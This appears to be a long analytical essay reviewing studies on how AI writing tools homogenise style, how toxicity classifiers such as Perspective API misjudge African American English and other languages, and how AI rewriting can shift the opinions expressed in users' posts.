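For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested ways to complete their sentences as they typed.

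AI cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds (35%) for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds (30%) for Americans. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

The paper nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, because it divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Indians scored lower on this measure because they accepted more suggestions, and AI text made up 53% of their essays compared with 42% for Americans. But the measure uses a person's overall writing speed rather than how much the tool increased it, so a fast typist who accepted one useless suggestion would score very well. Indians also modified suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), which is better evidence that the tool suited them less well.

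Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had AI and 0.54 when both did. This doesn't show which group's style moved, because similarity is the same in both directions. To find out, the researchers also compared essays when only one group had used AI. With AI, Indians' essays moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided style, and Americans' essays moved 0.12 towards the Indians' unaided style. Both shifts were small, but the Indian shift was nearly twice as large.

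The significance tests for these comparisons treat every pair of essays as a separate observation. The main test uses 6,960 pairs, but they come from only 118 people, and each essay appears in about 30 pairs. One unusual writer can therefore affect dozens of scores, so the tiny p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from a single essay, rather than a pair, whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. That is barely better than guessing "Indian" every time, which would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI.

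The essays show this loss. Without AI, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, and another described cooking biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg. With AI, a participant wrote that Diwali was "filled with happiness and warmth", and another praised biryani for its "rich flavors and spices". GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. These suggestions seem to have had little effect on which festival people chose, since about 13% of Indians wrote about Christmas with or without AI. They had more influence on how people described their own festivals.

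### AI's words in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of lasting influence than writing, because a writer may accept a suggestion and forget it at once, but people in conversation have to find their own words. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words AI favours, such as "significant", had become more common in conference talks as well as in papers. But researchers often read their talks from notes, which AI may have helped to write.

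*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), reduced this problem by analysing more than 800,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. For each word ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose popularity had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common.

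"Delve" then fell to 15% below its comparison. People may have begun to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular. These changes are good evidence that AI affects how people talk, but they do not show that people talk more alike. A word that spreads from a few speakers to many can add to a community's vocabulary, unless it replaces the alternatives.

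Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People also pick up words from human conversation partners, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The main difference is that millions of people talk to the same chatbot.

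*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) looked at what happens when students lose access to AI. In the first session, a detector found AI text in the essays of students who had been given access. In the second session, when those students wrote without AI, the detector no longer found any. The experiment also tested for homogenisation and found none. A detector could miss subtler habits, such as a preference for "mug" over "cup", but the result is evidence against the idea that brief use of AI permanently changes how people write. The lasting popularity of "showcase" among podcast speakers does not show what happens when people stop using ChatGPT, because those speakers could go on using it.

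### Reasons to accept some sameness

Schools, newspapers and scientific journals were standardising prose long before ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues found that variation in the complexity of computer-science abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. Shared conventions help readers. Scientists benefit from finding a paper's main result in the usual place, and few people would want more variety in the wording of medicine labels.

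A writer who dislikes one journal's or newspaper's house style can often try another, but the same few AI models now help with scientific abstracts, messages to neighbours and emails to a former spouse, which used to follow quite different conventions. AI rewriting may also remove more of the writer's own style from personal messages. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested whether computers could still identify a text's author after AI had rewritten it. Rewriting made this much harder for messages between people, which are mostly what civility tools deal with. It made little difference to writing organised around a topic, where the subject helped to identify the author.

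Second-language writers have the strongest reason to welcome a common style. A reviewer who sees awkward English may think less of the research, and a councillor may take a fluent complaint more seriously. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that AI rewriting makes it harder to tell a researcher's native language from an abstract. The paper describes its estimate as an upper bound because one model rewrote every abstract, whereas real researchers use AI selectively. Losing these traces of a native language may be well worth it for researchers whose papers keep coming back with complaints about the English. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding clues to a writer's identity could reduce discrimination.

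These findings show that a clue to the writer's origin becomes fainter, but not whether readers then give the writer a fairer hearing. Researchers could test that by comparing decisions on papers before and after editing. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also complicates the argument, because its Indian participants were mostly fluent and AI did not significantly reduce their grammatical errors. Better grammar therefore cannot account for most of the change in their writing, and an editor could have corrected their mistakes without removing details such as the nutmeg.

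Letting each writer decide may not be enough. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model the problem mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In one version of the model, each writer has a preferred style, *r*, and the AI has the same style, *q*, for everyone. Over time the writer's style settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If λ is the same for all writers, the difference between any two of them shrinks to 1 − λ of what it was, or 30% when λ = 0.7.

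In this model, writers conform because fluent, standard prose helps them, and they don't consider how their distinctiveness benefits others. Each writer can choose reasonably, and the group can still end up with less variety than it would have wanted. In the library example, each resident is more likely to be taken seriously with a polished comment, but the original comments together would have given the council a fuller picture.

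Thejaswi and colleagues also show that personalised models, which learn partly from each writer's own texts, can preserve differences between writers indefinitely. This result comes from equations and simulations, so it is little evidence of how current products behave. OurFamilyWizard gives parents some control by letting them choose a tone, but all parents choose from the same five.

Personalisation is also harder for a coaching tool than for an ordinary writing assistant. A model that had learned the angry resident's style would suggest "You idiots", because that is how he writes to the council. A useful coach would have to remove the insult but keep his bluntness and jokes, and somebody would still have to decide when a blunt remark becomes an insult.

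## Audits of what scoring tools count as civil

A few thousand online workers rated comments for Google's Jigsaw unit, and the classifiers behind Perspective API learned to imitate such ratings. These workers have in effect decided when a blunt remark counts as an insult on many news sites.

Audits of scoring tools find both errors and disagreements about civility that can look like errors. If everyone agrees that "Bloody hell, Priya, you're right" is friendly, a toxicity score of 0.9 is wrong. But if people disagree about whether it is uncivil to tell councillors they have never had a real job, no score will satisfy all of them, even from a more accurate classifier.

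### From ratings to a rule

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. For one of its public datasets, Jigsaw asked 5,000 crowd workers to rate about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. According to Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, the tool's classifier scores a new comment by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

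Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, whereas the workers' labelling instructions accepted either one. Swearing between friends could therefore be labelled toxic in the training data if a rater found it rude, even if it would not have made anyone leave.

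People don't always leave when a discussion turns nasty. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that the effect depends on the reader, though it doesn't refute the definition, because reading a hostile discussion is different from staying in one. Perspective has no information about the reader, the writer or the rest of the thread, and it scores only the first 501 characters of a comment.

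Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.8 as meaning that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, or that it has an 80% chance of being toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of comments of which half were toxic, and hardly any real forum has such a high share. Even if the scores were accurate on that set, a score of about 0.8 would mean only that toxic comments are four times as likely as harmless ones to receive it. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments are toxic, and that 8% of the toxic comments and 2% of the harmless ones score about 0.8. Then 4 toxic comments and 19 harmless ones would receive this score, so only about one in six comments with it would be toxic.

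The threshold determines which comments a scoring tool acts on. Coral, which makes comment software for news organisations, set its default threshold at 0.8. Writers whose comments scored higher saw a warning and could edit them. If the revised comment still scored too high, the software hid it until a moderator approved it, according to Coral's older documentation. Unlike Nextdoor's users, these writers could not post the comment anyway. A newsroom that never changed the default was applying a standard that nobody there had chosen. Many researchers also use a cut-off, such as 0.7, without justifying or even reporting it.

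### The same message in another dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of this kind of classifier. It found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. The same was true of tweets by people who identified themselves as African American.

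The classifiers had learned this from human raters. When Sap and colleagues told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that many of the original ratings were wrong by the raters' own standard because they had misread the dialect. Some raters may also have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

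The problem persists with language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. He wrote 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in standard American English, then a second version of each using African American English grammar. An invented example of such a pair is "You didn't tell anybody the meeting moved" and "You ain't tell nobody the meeting moved".

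Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only nine models.

This design doesn't require people to agree on how toxic a message is, because the correct rating should be the same for both versions if they mean the same thing. But Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features, and people who speak African American English may not write quite like that. Twenty pairs is also a small sample of angry messages.

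In a separate set of 15 self-introductions, the share that models judged professional in tone fell by 77 percentage points when the text was in African American English. This result is harder to classify than the higher anger ratings, which have no comparable justification. Many employers expect standard English at work, so a model could be accurately describing a real convention, however unfair it is.

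Törnberg also tested the effect of names. Models rated people with names common among Black Americans as more aggressive, but by only about 1 percentage point on average, and as slightly more employable. Dialect, by contrast, lowered employability ratings by 31 points. A company that audited its tool by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" could therefore miss the effect of dialect.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared the output of emotion classifiers with human annotators' judgements of real tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they counted only the judgements of African Americans who spoke it. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly labelled 60% of the non-angry tweets in this group as angry, compared with 25% of the other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o mini made fewer mistakes overall, but its error rate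 was 2.8 times as high on the dialect-heavy tweets as on the others.

These ratios are less certain than they look. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, and one or two of them labelled each dialect-heavy tweet, while the other tweets had more than three annotators on average. The ratios may therefore partly reflect this difference in labelling. A more telling result is that profanity influenced the models and the outside annotators more than it did the African American annotators, who were presumably better at telling when swearing was a joke.

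Coaching tools also write text, so the bias could change a person's dialect as well as their score. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns what people prefer. The reward models matched human preferences less well for African American English than for mainstream English, and often scored the mainstream version higher. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". Neither paper tested a coaching tool, but if a user asked one of these models to remove an insult, it might well remove the dialect too.

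### Languages with fewer examples

A single threshold can also be stricter in some languages than in others. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite the opposite problem in Hindi, where Perspective scored an abusive word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. With a threshold of 0.8, the insult would trigger a warning only in English.

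Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested whether five open systems could tell hateful messages in eleven languages from harmless ones that looked similar, and compared each system with an individual native speaker. The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

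Sabadin and colleagues also show how an audit can miss this. If a classifier gives nearly every comment in a language a low score, it rarely flags harmless comments. An audit that counts only false alarms will then rate the classifier as fair, even though it gives speakers of that language no protection from real abuse.

Swearing itself may be a smaller problem for scoring tools than critics assume. In a 2021 test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four models almost always recognised "That's a great fucking idea" and similar comments as harmless. But they classed as hateful most friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves. Training data contains many examples of harmless swearing but far fewer of reclaimed slurs.

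### One company's measure and its successors

Perspective's scores also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. If the update had a similar effect on news comments, a site with a threshold of 0.8 became far more lenient without changing its settings.

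Updating Perspective's model made sense because slurs and coded insults change, but users often didn't know it had been updated. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes that Perspective's maintainers had warned they could not announce every update. The paper advises researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones.

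The service closes on 31 December 2026, and rescoring will be impossible after that. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has evolved and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It also says it won't directly help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter the models' training text. If the same classifier does both jobs, the evaluation won't reveal its mistakes. It might remove harmless African American English from the training data, then rate the resulting model highly for not producing any. The field experiments by Foote and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues also depended on Perspective.

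None of the main replacements is easier to inspect in every respect. Anyone can download Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, and keep it unchanged. But its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and they warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the model's name. Its users would again depend on a single company, which caused the present difficulty.

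Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models from Meta and Google, take their definition of what to flag from written instructions. A forum could define incivility as insults aimed at other members and allow swearing, and anyone could read the rule. But Hartmann and colleagues note that people rarely keep track of versions of such instructions, and the instructions don't show how the model will apply them. The models in Törnberg's experiment received a plain question about each message and no information about dialect, yet dialect changed their answers. A forum would have to test the model on its own members' messages to find such an effect.

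Perspective may also look worse than its rivals because Jigsaw published more about it. Jigsaw reported that an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition to reduce such bias. Because it did not document who its annotators were, outsiders can measure Perspective's remaining biases but cannot trace them to particular raters, instructions or texts. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and model versions before the closure. They have also published scores for 5.9 million texts, so people can at least compare a new classifier with Perspective.

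### When annotators read the same post differently

All of these audits need a standard of correctness, but for many qualities people don't agree on one. D'Alonzo and colleagues give the clearest figures on this disagreement. Their trial of AI feedback used a codebook to set the standard for intellectual humility. Three annotators discussed 50 Reddit posts together, then labelled others independently, compared their answers and revised the codebook's definitions over several rounds.

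The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which rates how closely two annotators agree, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The average kappa was 0.63, but kappa varied widely between labels.

| Label | Counts as | Posts with the label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | Humble | 54 | 0.87 |
| Seeks out new information | Humble | 18 | 0.91 |
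| Engages respectfully with other perspectives | Humble | 11 | 0.38 |
| Polarising or tribalistic language | Arrogant | 21 | 0.67 |
| Condescending attitude | Arrogant | 23 | 0.36 |
| Close-minded absolutism | Arrogant | 16 | 0.22 |

Annotators can agree on nearly every post and still have a low kappa. Suppose two people each flag 4 of 100 posts for absolutism, but only one post is flagged by both. They agree on 94 posts, mostly because both see nothing wrong with them. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 92, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or roughly 0.22. Each person confirms only one of the other's four flags, so a flag from one of them is not reliable on its own.

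With so few examples of each label, the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. It is easy to see whether someone has written "I think" or asked a question, whereas condescension depends on how the reader imagines the writer's voice. One post in the codebook's absolutism category insists that impeachment does "ABSOLUTELY NOTHING". An annotator could read that as closed-minded or as an exasperated but fair description of how impeachment usually ends. This is a problem for coaching tools, because writers probably mind being called condescending much more than being praised for saying "I think".

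The three annotators later reviewed the posts and agreed on one label for each. Researchers need such labels to test a classifier, but the final dataset no longer shows where the annotators disagreed. GPT-4.1 classified about 40% of the arrogant posts as neutral. Some of those were surely errors, but others may have been posts that one of the annotators had also originally labeled neutral.

Low agreement can also mean that two groups have different standards. For anger in the Los Angeles tweets, kappa was 0.71 among Dorn's African American annotators and 0.50 among the others. This is weak evidence because the first group had only three people, but it fits the idea that speakers of a dialect share an understanding that outsiders lack. If so, averaging everyone's answers would give too little weight to the people who understood the tweets best.

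Some disagreements among annotators deserve less respect than others. Sabadin and colleagues describe research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in hostile language about Black people and more in African American English. Recording such differences is useful, but someone still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

### Constructive comments in India and the United States

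In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sharpest disagreements run between countries. They studied 99 people, about half from India and half from the United States. Earlier research suggested that Americans would prefer a logical argument for one position and Indians would prefer a comment that weighed several views and looked for a middle way.

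The participants read Reddit threads containing hostile comments about gay people or Muslims, then chose which of two GPT-4 replies, one in each style, was more constructive. They chose the balanced reply in 68% of cases. Americans chose it slightly more often than Indians (73% against 65%), the reverse of the prediction, though a gap of that size could be chance.

GPT-4 chose the balanced reply in 84% of cases, compared with 68% for humans. Shahid and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 2.46 times more likely to choose it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. GPT-4 chose it about a quarter more often than humans did. GPT-4 most often cited balance and politeness as its reasons, while people in both countries more often cited practical solutions and the use of logic and facts.

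There is no correct answer to which reply is more constructive, so GPT-4's choices can't be called errors. But a tool that graded comments by GPT-4's preferences would reward balance more than either group of users would. For example, it might mark down a resident who made a strong case for Saturday opening but didn't acknowledge the council's side.

The two replies differed in substance as well as style. In one published pair, both were supposed to support same-sex marriage. The logical reply cited laws that restrict gay and transgender people's rights and called for equal treatment. The balanced reply said that some people find the campaign too forceful and others find it necessary, and recommended mutual understanding. People who chose the balanced reply may have liked its tone or preferred one that hardly took a side. The participants were also paid online workers reading English, so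 they don't represent most people in India.

### When a facilitator should step in

A human facilitator can thank a quiet member, ask a question or calm a quarrel, but also has to decide when to leave people alone. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026), ten experts in computational social science read hundreds of six-comment excerpts from discussions and judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing. Six older open models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, did the same task.

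Most of the experts chose to do nothing in a large majority of cases. The models intervened much more often, usually with encouragement. In 36 cases, no expert agreed with the models' majority verdict. In one of these, people were discussing gender and changes in the labour market and telling stories from their own workplaces. The experts chose not to intervene. Tsirmpas and colleagues suggest that the models treated an ordinary conversation as an opportunity for praise.

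Models can also interrupt too little. In another test, models had to predict when the facilitator of a real discussion had spoken. Some predicted an intervention almost constantly and others hardly ever. Most predicted too few interventions in debates and other spoken discussions, but too many in disputes between Wikipedia editors. Newer models may behave differently.

The right number of interventions also depends on what counts as one. Suppose a facilitator on a group call says "Thank you, Joe" after Joe introduces himself. That is an intervention if everything a professional facilitator says counts, but not if the facilitator's job is only to prevent quarrels. The same behaviour from a model could therefore look intrusive under one definition and negligent under the other.

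The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too. One excerpt began with mild, carefully hedged comments about political correctness and moved on to a sharper exchange about injustice during the First World War. Half of the experts wanted to encourage the participants and half wanted to rein them in. Tsirmpas and colleagues think the two groups were paying attention to different parts of the excerpt. A tool that had to choose one response would have gone against half of the experts.

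## Audits of whether AI rewriting changes opinions

An AI tool can hold back someone's comment by giving it a biased score, or change what the comment argues by rewriting it in a biased way. A model has a directional bias if its edits tend to move the opinions in people's texts towards one side of an issue. Homogenisation is different, because a model could make everyone's posts sound alike without changing which side they take.

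Researchers have tested, mostly in separate studies, whether AI edits change the opinion in a text, readers' impression of the writer, and the writer's own view.

### Nine models and thirteen topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models short texts that people had written about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Some were old Twitter posts, which the models were asked to improve, make more engaging or polish. Others were single-sentence arguments from the web, which the models were asked to turn into posts. The models also had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The researchers did not ask for more civil versions, so the audit covers general editing, and a tool instructed to remove insults might behave differently.

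The researchers scored opinions by turning texts into vectors with embedding models, as studies of homogenisation do. For each topic, they averaged the vectors of texts already labelled "in favour" and, separately, those of texts labelled "against". A new text then scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it was closer to. They combined five such classifiers and gave the more accurate ones more weight. If a post scored 0.60 before editing and 0.68 afterwards, the edit had a bias of +0.08.

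Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved Twitter posts on average towards supporting abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, towards accepting that climate change is real, and away from atheism. Most of the other models did much the same. These averages leave out rewrites that reversed a post's position, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their views. Including the reversals gave similar results.

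The table shows how often rewrites by Gemma and by GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit, took the opposite side from the original text.

| Topic | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.92% | 60.8% | 0.42% |
| Climate change | 14.9% | 0.64% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.55% | 31.6% | 0.18% |
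| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% | 0.33% | 21.8% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% |

Luna's reversals on feminism are about 20 times as common in one direction as in the other. But the researchers used at most 200 posts from each side of a topic, and each model rewrote every post 15 times. The 18.8% is therefore a share of rewrites, not writers, and a few dozen posts may account for much of it.

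Some of the reversals are obvious without a classifier. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, took a tweet that cheered somebody on and called abortion murder, and turned it into a message about respect and dignity with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Another tweet mocked people who find melting ice alarming and called climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote it as an earnest warning tagged "#ClimateAction", possibly because it missed the sarcasm. If one side of an argument is more sarcastic, a model that takes sarcasm literally will reverse that side's posts more often, even if it isn't biased toward either side.

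A model's stated opinions would not reliably reveal these biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues also prompted each model to write a statement about every topic, and found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions in these statements and the direction of the model's edits. The models' statements about atheism were positive, but their edits tended to go against it.

### Whether the classifier can tell tone from opinion

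The classifiers' scores measure how confidently they place a text on one side, not how strongly the writer holds the view. In one example, a feminist tweeted sarcastically that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly. Llama replaced the sarcasm with a proud statement about equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The new version is easier to classify, but the writer was already a feminist. However, clearer writing alone can't explain a bias toward one side, because it should also make posts on the other side easier to classify, which would lower their scores.

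Tone is harder to rule out. If posts against feminism are usually more contemptuous than posts in favour of it, the average "against" vector would partly represent contempt, and removing the contempt from a post would move it towards "in favour". For example, a model might change the invented post "Feminists are idiots who don't care that boys are failing at school" to "We should also care about boys who are falling behind at school." Most readers would say that the edit removed the attack on feminism without adding support for it. But the classifiers have no neutral category, so any score above 0.5 counts as support.

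The researchers ran into this limitation when they tried to use the same classifiers on another kind of AI text. They found the classifiers inadequate because so much of the text was neutral. Polished posts may often be neutral too.

The classifiers put 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side, but only 82% of those about feminism. The audit used only posts they had classified correctly before editing, so they could be wrong only about the edited versions. Some of the changes counted in Luna's 18.8% are therefore probably classification errors. Random errors would affect both sides about equally, so they alone don't explain the gap between 18.8% and the 0.92% in the other direction, but errors caused by tone could be as lopsided as the results.

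Gemma's bias towards both Clinton and Trump also suggests that tone affects the scores, because a model that makes everything sound more positive would favour both, while one with a political preference probably wouldn't. The atheism scores look doubtful too. A tweet by someone whose friends keep asking if he will become a vicar scored 0.23, and a more cheerful version scored 0.06, although neither expresses a view on atheism.

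Good evidence also suggests that the classifiers detect real changes of opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, in several strengths, and repeated the edits. More liberal instructions raised the scores of posts about Clinton and lowered those of posts about Trump, while conservative ones weakened and eventually reversed the bias in favour of abortion. The classifiers would have missed this if they measured only cheerfulness. The test does not show how much of the original bias reflected tone rather than opinion. To find out, researchers could have people rewrite the same posts politely without changing the opinion, then check whether the scores stayed the same.

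### What human readers see in edited text

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead. The researchers asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote a paragraph from each writer's bullet points, full text or 0-to-100 rating of agreement, and the writer could edit the result. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced any of them.

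Readers thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs had more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8) but less angry (by 3.7). In contrast, essays about money and happiness became more neutral when people let a chatbot write them. The results may differ because Röttger's models always received an opinion to argue for.

Making opinions sound more extreme is different from pushing them in one direction. If supporters and opponents of a policy both sound more extreme, the two sides may seem further apart while the average opinion stays the same. The effects were also smaller when the model worked from a complete paragraph, as a coaching tool would. Ratings of 20 qualities then changed by an average of 5 or 6 points, compared with 10.5 when the model knew only the writer's level of agreement.

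Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up, some writers saw a warning that AI tends to make views seem more extreme, but they edited no more often and liked the AI version just as much.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not work reliably either. Perceived extremity rose 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several versions and two other models, trained on readers' ratings, selected the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's own. But the share of writers who preferred the AI text also fell, from 59% to 49%, probably because the selected versions seemed less clear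 and confident. A company that wants people to accept its rewrites therefore has a reason not to use the more faithful method.

In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further than human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and close to zero where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes AI text persuasive. They may be right, but AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the human texts in the 2.9-point comparison may have been unusually unpersuasive.

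### How a small nudge could grow

Even a small bias might matter if the same model edits millions of posts. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence one another's opinions.

Opinions again run from 0 to 1. When someone with opinion *x* writes a post, the AI edits it so that readers see the opinion *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*. The AI's neutral point, *ν*, is the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps. In every round, people form a new opinion by combining the opinion they started with (weight *λ*) and the average of the edited opinions they read (weight 1 − *λ*). A high *λ* means people are stubborn.

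The simplest case is a population in which everybody starts at the same opinion, *x*₀, and is equally stubborn. They all change together, so it makes no difference who reads whom. After each round, the new opinion is

*λx*₀ + (1 − *λ*)[*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*].

Opinions stop changing when the new opinion equals the old one. Setting this expression equal to *x* and solving gives the equilibrium:

*x* = [*λx*₀ + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)*ν*] / [1 − (1 − *λ*)*m*].

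Suppose everyone starts at the midpoint, 0.5, and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. With *m* = 0.8, the first edited posts express 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, so a single edit shifts the expressed opinion by 0.04. With *λ* = 0.2, people who read these posts move to 0.532. They write their next posts from that opinion, the AI edits those too, and the next two rounds bring them to 0.552 and 0.566. The equilibrium is 0.212 / 0.36, or about 0.589. The total shift of 0.09 is more than twice the effect of one edit.

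Opinions never reach the AI's 0.7, because people keep returning to their starting view. If they are more stubborn, with *λ* = 0.5, the equilibrium is only 0.533, and the total shift is smaller than the shift from a single edit. The network amplifies the bias only when *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to the average opinion when people start with different views, if they are equally stubborn and each person has the same total influence on others.

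The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, in which 60% of the users had Gemma edit their posts. In the most extreme case, the average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. Only the network and the measured effects of Gemma's edits came from data. The researchers made up the users' starting opinions and stubbornness.

Several assumptions drive the amplification. Readers take every edited post at face value and shift their opinions towards it, even if it sounds like AI. They return to the same topic round after round, and no news event or offline conversation pulls them back. Those who use the AI apply it to every post and never reject an edit for misstating their view. In the gun-policy chats, by contrast, AI rewrites left both people's policy views unchanged, although one short chat is a weak test of a process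 that takes many rounds.

The simulations also treat the classifiers' scores as opinions. If a higher score only means that a post sounds friendlier, readers may have no new opinion to adopt, and the network may have nothing to amplify. The simulations show what would have to be true for a small bias to matter, but they can't predict how far opinion on a real platform would move.

### One line in Grok's instructions

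A platform can also introduce a bias through its instructions to a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers background on a post. The feature can affect what readers think the writer meant and whether they believe the post, though it doesn't rewrite anything. X had published the instructions, so the researchers could run them through Grok themselves.

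Grok explained each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion five times, making three points per explanation. GPT-5.4 classified the 1,170 points as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the points supported its position and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported its position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

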